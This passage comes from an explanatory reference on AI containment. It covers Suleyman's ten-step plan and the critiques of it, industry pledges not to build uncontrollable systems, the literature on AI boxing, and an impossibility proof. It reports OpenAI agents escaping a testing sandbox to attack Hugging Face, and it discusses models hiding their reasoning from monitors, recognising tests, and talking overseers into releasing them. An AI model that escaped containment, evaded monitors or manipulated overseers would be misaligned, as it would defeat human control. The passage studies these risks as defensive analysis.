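The eighth step is for companies that find a risk or suffer a failure to tell the rest of the world promptly, much as airlines do after crashes. Suleyman suggested to Wiblin that AI companies share newly found weaknesses with each other confidentially for about 60 days before making them public. The book also proposes that scientists adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and pause before they publish.

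Kirkus Reviews considered a culture of caution the key step. The LessWrong reviewer was less sure, because learning from failures works only if failures get worse gradually. Investigators could make aviation safe by studying many crashes because no single crash threatened the whole industry or the general population. If the first serious AI failure is a catastrophe, nobody will be in a position to apply the lesson.

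The ninth step is a popular movement. Suleyman told Heuer that governments and companies responded meaningfully to climate change only once ordinary people made it a priority, and he wants the same for AI. The book suggests citizens' assemblies as one way to involve the public. The climate comparison slightly weakens his case, because the book's third chapter lists the effort to cut carbon emissions among the attempts at containment that have only "a shaky purchase".

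The tenth step is to make the other nine reinforce each other, which people have to keep working at forever. (The list printed with Heuer's interview has a different tenth step, which is to avoid relying too much on delay and to move towards a new, fairly stable balance.) The plan needs this coherence because the step on makers conflicts with the one on choke points, which also conflicts with the one on alliances. However, the book offers no rule for deciding which step gives way.

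Suleyman is more open about the drawbacks of containment in one passage than in any of the ten headings. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* quotes the book as saying that some limits on spread are necessary and that this means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders". Suleyman admits there that he is not always sure where the right balance lies. He is equally worried about too much control, and Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025) quotes his warning that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia". Neither warning specifies what governments may censor.

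### What the 2024 essay adds

The *Foreign Affairs* essay is sometimes more demanding than the book but rarely more detailed. In the essay, Suleyman says containment "must include" licensing, which was already in the book's sixth step, and critics on company staffs. He also wants audit mechanisms to enforce compliance as well as monitor it, and mentions huge public programmes to soften job losses.

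The main new element is a demand for mechanisms that "guarantee access to advanced systems". He does not say whose access. If he means inspectors, this would make audits possible and might be the most useful sentence in the essay. If he means the public, it is a promise to spread the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the book's passage on censorship.

### What reviewers found wanting

Mitcham and Fuchs found "something deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals. They were less critical of the steps involving governments and alliances, because the European Parliament and the US Congress were already working on rules for AI. But they doubted that European or American leadership could set rules for the whole world, and asked whether any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous projects. They also wondered if Suleyman was guilty of pessimism aversion,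 the habit he criticises in others.

In Strategic Studies Quarterly, the Air Force captain Brad Worley called most if not all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost, though he thought them a good start to a conversation. His criticism is too sweeping. An Apollo programme would be expensive, but asking a company how large its model is would cost almost nothing, and banks have checked their customers for years.

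The cognitive scientist Peter Khooshabeh and the army colonel Robert Underwood raise a more fundamental objection in NDU Press. They accept Suleyman's account of the problem but think he relies too much on the nation-state. They argue that no single state can contain an American or Chinese advance if almost anyone will be able to use it, and that states that compete by habit will not cooperate enough unless they give up some sovereignty. They overstate his neglect of international measures, since one of his steps is treaties. But they are right that his plan leaves every important decision with the states, because the authority he proposes could only audit.

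Suleyman can answer some of these criticisms, since he never claimed that laws would be enough. He wrote in 2023 that regulation does not stop accidents or determined criminals, and that regulators can only prepare for what they can anticipate. In the later essay he calls containment "the first critical step" rather than a final answer. He also told Heuer that no element of it "is easy or has obvious precedents", but this understates the precedents, since he takes much of his list from banking and aviation.

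This is a fair answer to the complaint that the steps are too hard, since hard steps may still be worth starting, but it doesn't address the complaint that they are vague. People can't begin a first step without knowing what it is, and they can't tell whether they have finished it unless someone can check.

### Which steps could anyone check?

A simple test helps to separate rules from hopes. It is this reference's own, and neither Suleyman nor his reviewers use it. Containment is in operation only if there is:

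1. a stated trigger, meaning a condition under which somebody has to act;
2. a specified measure, meaning what they have to do;
3. an independent checker, who does not answer to the people being checked;
4. a consequence if they fail.

Aircraft licensing, Suleyman's favourite success, easily meets all four conditions. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner (trigger) has to show a public regulator (checker) that the design meets safety standards (measure), and the regulator can keep the plane on the ground (consequence). But a rule with a badly chosen standard could also meet all four conditions and leave people in as much danger as before.

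Here is how the ten steps do as written:

| Step | Trigger | Measure | Independent checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Doing frontier research, for the spending rule | A minimum share of the budget; an off switch that nobody can yet build | None named | None named |
| Audits | A DNA order or a new customer | Screening and identity checks | Implied | None named |
| Choke points | An attempt to export advanced chips | Export controls | The American government | Penalties under existing law |
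| Makers | None | None | None | None |
| Businesses | None | New company structures, without a design | None | None |
| Governments | Building one of the "most sophisticated" systems | Risk assessments, records and monitoring | The licensing authority | Loss of the licence, by implication |
| Alliances | None | International audits | The AI Audit Authority | None |
| Culture | A failure or a newly found risk | Telling others | None | None |
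| Movements | None | None | None | None |
| Narrow path | None | None | None | None |

Only choke points pass outright, because the book is describing a law that the United States had already made. Licensing comes next. Its main gap is that a company could not know when it had crossed the "most sophisticated" threshold and needed a licence. Suleyman's scale audits could help fill that gap, since a regulator that knew the size of every new model could require a licence above a set size.

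Audits would need only a penalty and a named auditor. A company could meet the spending rule by relabelling ordinary work as safety research, so the checker would have to judge what the research was for as well as add up the invoices. The duty to disclose failures is clear enough, but outsiders may never learn about a failure that a company kept quiet.

The steps on makers, businesses, movements and the narrow path are aims. That is acceptable for movements, which regulators should not be inspecting anyway, and public pressure may be what gets the other measures passed. It is a more serious problem for businesses, because companies hold the technology and nothing in the step on how they govern themselves would stop a board from changing its mind.

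## Must AI be containable before it is built or released?

In 2023 Suleyman argued that containment must be possible, but he did not argue that companies should wait for it. He added that condition about two years later and has worded it differently almost every time since. Some versions would prevent a company from training a model at all, while others would only prevent it from selling one.

### What he asked for in 2023

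None of the ten steps in *The Coming Wave* forbids a company from building a system it cannot contain. Licensing comes closest, because only certified developers could make the most sophisticated systems. But a licence mostly depends on how a developer behaves, and nobody would have to show, before work on a system begins, that it can be shut down.

He was no stricter in interviews. He told Axios that he would rather act too early than delay regulation, but also that he would welcome governments in once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day, by which time those larger models would already exist. He thought people would keep control because AI depends on chips and cables, and because even an open model would run on the internet, which he called "quite a well-policed environment". Experts were less confident. Only 19% of the 213 surveyed by Generation Lab for Axios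 felt sure that humans would stay in control.

### How the condition took shape

In the section "Containment is necessary" of his November 2025 essay, Suleyman admits that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert has given him a reassuring answer about how to contain a superintelligence. Yet he then calls for "provable, robust containment and alignment alongside it". "Alongside" describes two projects that run together, so one does not have to succeed before the other may start. In a shorter version for newspapers, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he ruled out "an unbounded entity with total autonomy". That limits the type of design Microsoft will build, but does not require anyone to demonstrate containment.

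Suleyman made the condition explicit a month later, in an interview with Bloomberg (2025). He said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. The interviewer asked if this meant he would not release a superintelligence tool until he was confident that people could control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," he answered, calling containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" and "red lines".

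Within a few minutes, Microsoft's AI chief had accepted one condition on development and another on release, and news reports emphasised different ones. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) describes a promise to halt work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* also reports that promise, but says the red lines apply to releasing superintelligent tools. A company that accepted only the condition on release could spend years developing a superintelligent system.

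He was also vague about when the pledge would apply. He named three capabilities that raise the risk: setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. He expected them to emerge within five or perhaps ten years, but asked only for caution, audits, more government involvement and public statements about how close each company was. He did not make clear in the interview whether Microsoft would have to stop if a model had all three.

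In January 2026 he wrote on X, "You can't steer something you can't control," according to the article *Microsoft AI CEO*. He added that "containment has to come first", or else alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". LatestLY (2026) paraphrased the same message on 11 January.

By September, Suleyman had returned to a simpler wording, telling Fortune in an interview that "we don't want to create something that we can't control" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). A few days later, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软AI CEO苏莱曼：我们不应创造自己无法控制的东西* (2026), quoted him saying much the same thing and adding that AI would lose its basic purpose if it produced something stronger than all of humanity that nobody could control.

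In an Axios interview on 30 November 2026, Microsoft's AI chief spoke of not building what "we can't align", a line that International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) put under a headline about control. The change to alignment as the condition may mean little. He may simply have answered in the interviewer's terms, since the question, as The News International reported, was about keeping AI aligned with human well-being.

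These statements are consistent if he thinks containment and alignment are both necessary, so that a company should stop when it lacks either. But they conflict over a system that its makers can contain and have no idea how to align. In November he said not to build such a system, though in January he seemed to allow it, since putting containment first means expecting to have a contained system whose alignment is unfinished. An executive can leave this open in an interview, but a regulator turning the condition into a rule would have to decide whether such a system may be built.

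### Who else has said it

Suleyman's pledge was not new as a condition on release, though he told Bloomberg it was "a novel position in the industry". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on the same day as his November essay, said that obviously nobody should deploy a superintelligent system that they cannot "robustly align and control". Suleyman's promise to stop development went further than that statement, although OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it got closer to AI that improves itself.

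OpenAI's statements became stricter in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that developers must scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted governments to turn companies' promises into safety requirements that developers must meet to continue, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, his colleague Lehane (2026) wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" and promised that OpenAI would slow or stop developing any system it could not sufficiently safeguard.

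Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke in 2024 in favour of releasing models in stages, with adversarial testing first, then a closed trial, then public release. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the ABC programme *This Week* in December 2024 that people should think seriously about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. Earlier that year he predicted in *Noema* that the most powerful computers in America and China would end up on army bases, behind barbed wire. Schmidt's remarks concern what to do with a system that is already running and where powerful computers will be kept, rather than conditions for building or releasing an AI system.

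By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" but wants companies to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, International Business Times reports. He also wrote, according to The News International, that nobody can reduce the risks to zero. This is a problem for Suleyman's promise to "prove" that a system will remain safe. Regulators approve airliners despite some risk of a crash because they have decided how small that risk must be. Until somebody does the same for AI, an executive could use the word "prove" to justify any decision, from stopping all development to stopping none.

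Suleyman said everybody in the industry has to sign up to his red lines. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported Amodei's plan that September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join, citing liability and competition. Constantin (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs were making the same argument in a lawsuit against four of his rivals.

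That refusal is awkward for Suleyman because in 2023 he defended building large models at Inflection by arguing that staying out would not make anyone else less likely to build them. If he was right, Microsoft's pledge will not stop others from building an uncontrollable system, though it could still keep Microsoft from building one.

### Before what, exactly?

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at writing software and breaking into computers. The company finishes training it in January, lets its own engineers use it from February, sells access from September and publishes the weights a year later. In March, before anyone outside the company can use it, the model breaks into another firm's network while improving the company's software, because this helps it finish the task.

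| The company must show containment before | What it may do without showing it | What happens in March |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Plan it and study smaller ones | Nothing, because the model does not exist |
| Using it inside the company | Train it and test it in isolation | Nothing, unless it escaped the tests |
| Releasing it to the public | Use it internally for as long as it likes, even to build its successor | The break-in, six months before the rule applies |
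| Publishing its weights | All of that, and sell access to millions | The break-in, eighteen months before the rule applies |

Suleyman's "we should not build it" belongs in the first row. OpenAI's November 2025 sentence fits most naturally in the third, because readers will usually take "deploy" to mean release, though it could include use inside the company. Suleyman's pledge not to "continue to develop" a runaway system falls between the rows. Under it, Microsoft could start training but would have to stop if the model looked dangerous, so the pledge works only if someone notices the danger in time.

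A rule about release comes too late for this danger, which is plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. People had still stepped in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. According to Herrera, OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lehane wants companies to notify the victims when a model breaks into another organisation's systems "during development or evaluation", which implies that models can cause harm before release.

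OpenAI does have an internal gate of this kind. Lehane says its GPT-6 Astra model had to pass an alignment test before "broader internal deployment". The word "broader" implies that some employees could use it earlier. He also mentions monitoring models while they use software tools in training, so a model may be acting on real computers before anyone has formally started using it. The first two rows are therefore less distinct than the table suggests.

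The later gates are still useful against misuse. A few hundred vetted engineers are unlikely to include someone planning a cyberattack, but millions of customers certainly will. Publishing a model's weights deserves its own gate because it is irreversible, so a model could pass a fair test for public release and still fail one for publishing its weights. Suleyman had this gate in mind when he warned 80,000 Hours about open models in 2023.

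### Can anyone show it in advance?

The strictest version is difficult to apply because there is no system to examine before training, and afterwards the company has already built it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

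Given this dilemma, a containment requirement for AI seems either arbitrary or too late. A regulator who demands containment before training has to judge a model from its design and expected size. A regulator who waits for evidence from daily use will be dealing with a product that customers and investors already depend on.

The usual reply is that developers can decide in stages. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends deploying less powerful versions first, to avoid having "one shot to get it right". Pachocki similarly wants developers to build up safety cases step by step. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In practice, a company would train a small model, test whether its safeguards hold, and use the result to decide whether to train a bigger one. It could test the bigger one several times during training, then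 let a few employees use it in isolation, then more of them. The company would learn a little more at each stage before committing to the next.

Engineers handle most dangerous machines this way, and it is much better than guessing, but it relies on each model being a decent guide to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI expects progress without sudden jumps, even though AI has already made several. Reed, writing about a research group called Resolution, makes the related point that experiments on today's models can approximate superintelligence only "from below". Resolution hopes to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to capture problems that arise only above human level.

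Small chances of a jump also add up. If each new generation independently has a 2% chance of gaining a dangerous ability that the tests miss, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is about 18%.

Pachocki provides some of the best evidence for the objection, although he supports working in stages. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write before answering, and he reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. A staged approach needs stronger evidence as models become more powerful, but this evidence is getting weaker.

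Still, the dilemma applies less to containment than to alignment. A company can test a container before it has a model to put inside. It can check whether the machines have any connection to the internet and whether the power switch works, and it can pay people to try to break in or out, with help from its existing models. But it cannot know how strong the new model will be, so before training it can show only that its safeguards hold against the best attackers available, not that they will hold against the new model. It cannot test the new model's alignment at all before training, because a model that does not exist has no goals to examine. At that point, "if we can't align it" can only mean that the company has no method that worked on earlier models.

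Collingridge thought that people should favour technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake, and keep them changeable even once they were in wide use, rather than demand better forecasts. This is very close to the definition of containment in Suleyman's glossary. It also suggests that regulators would do better to ask whether a company could undo its next step if it turned out badly than to ask whether a system is safe. A company can fairly easily undo training a model in isolation by deleting the model, but it can never undo publishing the weights.

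How cautious to be when the evidence is thin depends on how much society would lose by waiting. Reed reports the view that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if nobody trained new ones. If so, the loss would be modest. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. If he is right, a company that stops alone may leave everyone else more exposed. But this argument is weak against a condition that all the leading companies have to meet, because such a condition would also hold back the attackers.

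Someone also has to decide whether a company has met the condition. Suleyman asked in his essay "who makes that assessment?" and did not answer. In September 2026 he told Herrera that companies should disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties". He also listed the obstacles to placing evaluators inside companies, starting with the difficulty of finding a neutral one. As he has stated it, the precondition has a rough trigger and a clear required response, which is to stop, but no independent checker or penalty.

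### Containment first or alignment first?

Suleyman's line about steering is close to a tautology, since steering is a kind of control. His claim that alignment without containment amounts to "asking nicely" is more interesting, and current training methods give it some support. Pachocki writes that rewarding a model for good behaviour works well on average but can fail in situations its training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but went beyond their task in other ways. A network barrier, by contrast, does not depend on what a model learned in training.

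Containment makes AI less convenient and less useful. Suleyman told Bloomberg about a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that shops in the user's browser and asks permission before every action. That requirement is a small form of containment, and the first thing an impatient customer will want to turn off. An AI with no access to anything is fairly safe but not very useful, so its owners will always have reasons to give it more access. Containment also stops working if the model is stolen. A thief who copies the weights escapes the data centre's safeguards but still gets whatever alignment the model has, though the thief may be able to train that away.

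Pachocki puts more weight on alignment. He distinguishes goal alignment, roughly whether an AI tries to do the task people set, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is strange. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, because future systems will need to hold human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. This is in effect a plan for when containment fails, and worth taking seriously for anyone who expects it to fail.

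Suleyman worries that some work on alignment makes containment harder. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that the way Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. If he is right, a company could lose some control over a model by trying to give it a better character. But a model with good values might also be more willing to let people correct it, and researchers would have to test which effect is larger.

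The choice matters less if alignment is nearly solved, but Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. It does describe a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even a 5–8% chance is much too large for a company to rely on alignment alone.

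The most sensible order depends on what a company can check at each stage. It should test its container before training, since it can do so without the model. It can look for evidence of alignment only once the model exists, so it should do that before each loosening of the restrictions: before engineers use the model widely, before customers do, and above all before anyone can download it. This is roughly the order Suleyman gave in January. His November sentence applies if the evidence of alignment never comes. Stopping is then safer than keeping the model locked up for good, because the company would be paying for a very expensive machine it could hardly use, and every year it would have a stronger reason to loosen the restrictions.

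## Can a system more capable than its makers be contained?

Before a company trains a new model, it can test its container only against attackers who already exist. A superintelligence would almost by definition be better than all of them. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated this problem for years under the name "boxing". It is also a current problem. In 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

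### Boxing

A boxed AI system might have no internet connection, no machinery to operate and only a narrow channel to the people who run it.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered an ideal form of containment, in which researchers would create an AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaved, and let it out only if it proved benign. He concluded that a leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful only if people look at what it does, and once they look, it can influence them. A system that understood human psychology well enough could talk them into letting it out. To prevent this, its makers would also have to keep information about humanity out of the box, which is hopeless for today's language models because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Chalmers still favoured starting with a box, because it might hold early systems long enough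 for researchers to study them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. Even an Oracle could flatter, bribe or threaten the people who consult it, or give them an answer whose consequences they fail to foresee. Armstrong and his colleagues thought an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

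There is a little evidence that a contained AI could persuade people to release it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in conversations with volunteers, and some of them let him out even though they stood to lose money by doing so. Other people later got the same result. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, and a handful of games between volunteers can't show how a trained security team would behave. But since a human did this using only text, it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence couldn't.

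*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) addresses the more practical question of how to build a container in which researchers can safely test an AI whose abilities and motives they do not know. Its example is a very capable AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them skip levels or run their own code inside the game. The AI would treat such bugs as part of its world. If each one brought a higher score, it would have reason to look for more, first in the game and then in the computer running it. It would not need a wish to escape, because leaving the game would be a way to get more points.

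Researchers run tests to find out whether a system is dangerous, but if it is, the tests may not be safe to run. Babcock and colleagues also expect that an AI that knows about a test will probably try to pass it, even if it lacks the property the researchers are testing for.

A container for an AI has to block every unintended communication channel and keep the AI away from the logs that researchers use to study it. It needs tripwires that shut the AI down if it misbehaves, and the AI must not be able to remove them or examine them closely. Researchers must be able to repeat a test exactly, keep separate experiments from communicating, and restore the machine to a clean state afterwards. Disconnecting the computer from the internet meets only some of these requirements. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met them all, though they thought it could be built mostly from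 existing tools.

### The price of a tighter box

Limiting how much an AI can output makes it easier to contain but less useful. The table below illustrates this trade-off by counting the different outputs a system could produce in one session.

| What the system may put out | Possible outputs | What a person can check beforehand | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | Both answers | Settling a single question |
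| Ten answers with four options each | About a million | Every option, but hardly every combination | Sorting cases, choosing between plans that people wrote |
| 1,000 characters of plain text | About 10^1,431 | Almost nothing | Explanations, advice, short programs |
| Free use of a computer with internet access | No practical limit | Nothing | Much of what people do in offices |

In the first row, a reviewer can decide in advance whether acting on either answer would be acceptable. Nobody can do that in the third row, because there are far more possible answers than atoms in the observable universe. A narrow channel limits how far a system can steer people, but it doesn't make the answers true, so even a yes or no can do damage if people trust it, for example when the question is whether a drug is safe.

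Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they hinder the AI system and its developers. A light measure, such as an off button within easy reach, burdens developers about as much as adopting new software. A medium measure noticeably slows the system or the people working on it. A heavy measure, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, severely limits the AI's usefulness. The researchers thought light measures were enough for the AI work being done in 2016, but unlikely to be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

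They also thought that the heavy measures earlier researchers had proposed were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. This seems right. The AI agents that companies now sell belong in or near the bottom row of the table, because most of the useful work is there.

### A proof that perfect containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) sets these practical difficulties aside. It assumes that someone has written a perfectly reliable set of control rules in precise code, and presents a mathematical proof that even those rules could not guarantee containment.

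The argument relies on a result from the 1930s about the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, called Halt, someone could write a program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite of what Halt predicts, running forever if Halt predicts it will stop and stopping if Halt predicts it will run forever. Halt would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

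The proof about containment goes as follows:

1. Let R be an AI's program and D the information it receives about the world. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always says correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. A perfect container would block R when Harm says yes and let it run when Harm says no.
3. Now take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that begins by running T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do something that certainly harms people.
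4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
5. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) gives the answer yes exactly when T halts on I.
6. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Nobody can do that, so Harm cannot exist. A perfect container cannot exist either, because its decision to block or allow HaltHarm would give away the same answer.

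Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including one that harms people. It could, for instance, run a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and harms people if it finds one. Nobody could tell whether that program was dangerous without settling the conjecture.

The proof is correct, but none of its steps depends on the system being intelligent. It applies just as well to an ordinary laptop, which can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less acknowledge this. They point out that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is sensible, but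 it is based on how capable and hard to predict a superintelligence would be, which the theorem doesn't address.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still work out what particular programs will do. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property they want, and they have done this for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. This works only when the programs and their inputs are quite restricted. Alfonseca and colleagues think that makes it useless for superintelligence, since a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need unrestricted programs and the whole state of the world as its input. Their proof doesn't establish this claim, and it isn't obviously right. Forecasting an epidemic takes a lot of data and computation, but it doesn't require letting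 the machine run arbitrary code.

Real computers also have finite memory, which in theory makes the halting problem solvable for them. A machine with no outside input that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so an observer only has to wait for it to stop or repeat. This doesn't help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

A more important gap is in the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. The second condition excludes a container that blocks everything, which would never let any harm through and which no theorem rules out.

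A more useful container would search for a proof that a proposed action was safe for a fixed time, such as an hour, and refuse the action if it found none. It would always reach a decision and, given a correct definition of harm, would never approve a harmful action, but it would reject many harmless ones. This brings back the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because people want a superintelligence for ideas they could not have had themselves, and those are the ideas they will find hardest to verify.

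Engineers can verify the container instead of the AI. Suppose a small program passes on the digits 0 to 9 from an AI's output and discards everything else. Engineers can prove that it does this whatever the AI sends, without knowing the AI's goals or plans. The proof would not cover hardware faults or the judgement of the people who read the digits, but it would remove one large source of doubt.

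Most safety engineering does not aim for certainty. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about once in 1,000. The theorem does not apply to this kind of assurance, but the assurance holds only if later use resembles the trials. That is a poor assumption if the system can recognise a test, or if the trials used a much weaker model.

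Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, raised the worry about weaker models in an interview with Reed. He said the leading companies' plans for superintelligence combine training models to have good character, using models to help supervise models, and monitoring them closely. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects "some notion of phase shift" when models pass human level.

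Irving saw a small version of this at DeepMind. Researchers there trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they also trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote horrible poems about race. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and Irving allows that better models may generalise better, but he argues that companies rely on such generalisation more than they should.

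### Several imperfect layers

If no barrier is reliable by itself, it makes sense to use several. Babcock and colleagues recommend nesting them, so that an AI must break the inner layers before it can attack an outer one, and adding alarms that give developers time to shut it down between breaches.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can achieve. Suppose a company surrounds an AI with four safeguards: a filter on its requests, an isolated computer, a monitoring program and a person who approves its actions. Each one fails to stop 10% of dangerous attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is

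0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 attempts. This is very good for four mediocre safeguards.

Now suppose that in 2% of attempts, some shared cause defeats all four at once. The chance of total failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 2%, which is 200 times worse. A fifth independent safeguard would improve the first figure to one in 100,000 but would hardly change the second. The company would do far better to spend its money on finding and removing the shared cause.

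It is easy to give safeguards a shared cause of failure by accident. All four may depend on the same computers, or one engineer may have the authority to turn them all off. A company might use the same AI model for the filter and the monitor, and then a request that gets past one will probably get past the other. Perhaps the most worrying shared cause is the contained system's own ability. If it is better at security than everyone who designed the safeguards, whatever helped it through one layer will probably help it through the next. The figure of one in 10,000 is therefore least trustworthy for a superintelligence.

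The risk of escape also depends on how many attempts the system makes. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a system that makes 10,000 separate attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Alarms can reduce this risk if people act on them, because shutting the system down after its first failed attempt prevents the rest.

### Humanist Superintelligence

Microsoft's answer is to avoid building systems that would need such strong containment. It calls its alternative Humanist Superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays subordinate to people. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman describes a set of systems that each address a particular problem and tend to keep to one domain. He summarizes the approach as getting the benefits of science and invention without the "uncontrollable risks." *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, a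 digest of news coverage, relays a Semafor interview in which he set rules against the three capabilities he also named to Bloomberg: total autonomy, self-improvement and setting its own goals.

Chess programs have played far better than their makers for decades, but nobody worries about containing them because chess is all they can do. If superintelligence arrived as a collection of such specialists, containing it would be fairly easy.

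A system can have a narrow job without having narrow abilities. A company could use a general-purpose model only to play chess and leave its other abilities intact. That model would need something to restrict it to chess, whereas a program that can only play chess needs almost no containment.

Suleyman's examples mostly seem to need general abilities. One is an AI companion for everyone, which would have the very broad job of helping people learn, get things done and cope with the mental load of daily life. Another is clean energy, where he expects AI to help with batteries, new materials, supply chains and fusion. Microsoft presented a reasoning model and a coding model in the same spirit at its 2026 Build conference, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. Limiting a model to reasoning or coding would not restrict it much. As Suleyman told Herrera that September,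 "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems."

The rule about goals also helps less than it appears to. In the Mario example, people chose the goal, and the danger came from the steps the AI took to reach it. Any system that makes plans has to choose some of its own steps. Banning self-improvement is more useful, because a system that can't improve itself stays close to the one people tested.

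Limits on autonomy do the most to contain a general-purpose system, at least while the person in charge can judge what it proposes. Almost anyone can check a shopping basket before paying, but few people can properly check ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code, and someone who has to do it every hour will soon approve everything. Such limits also make a system slower. Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem.

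### The test case: MAI-DxO

Suleyman's main example of a narrower superintelligence is MAI-DxO, a medical diagnosis system. He writes that such focused systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He and his colleagues at Microsoft AI described the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025).

The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into games. The player starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. One language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one. They also estimated what the visits and tests would have cost.

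| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

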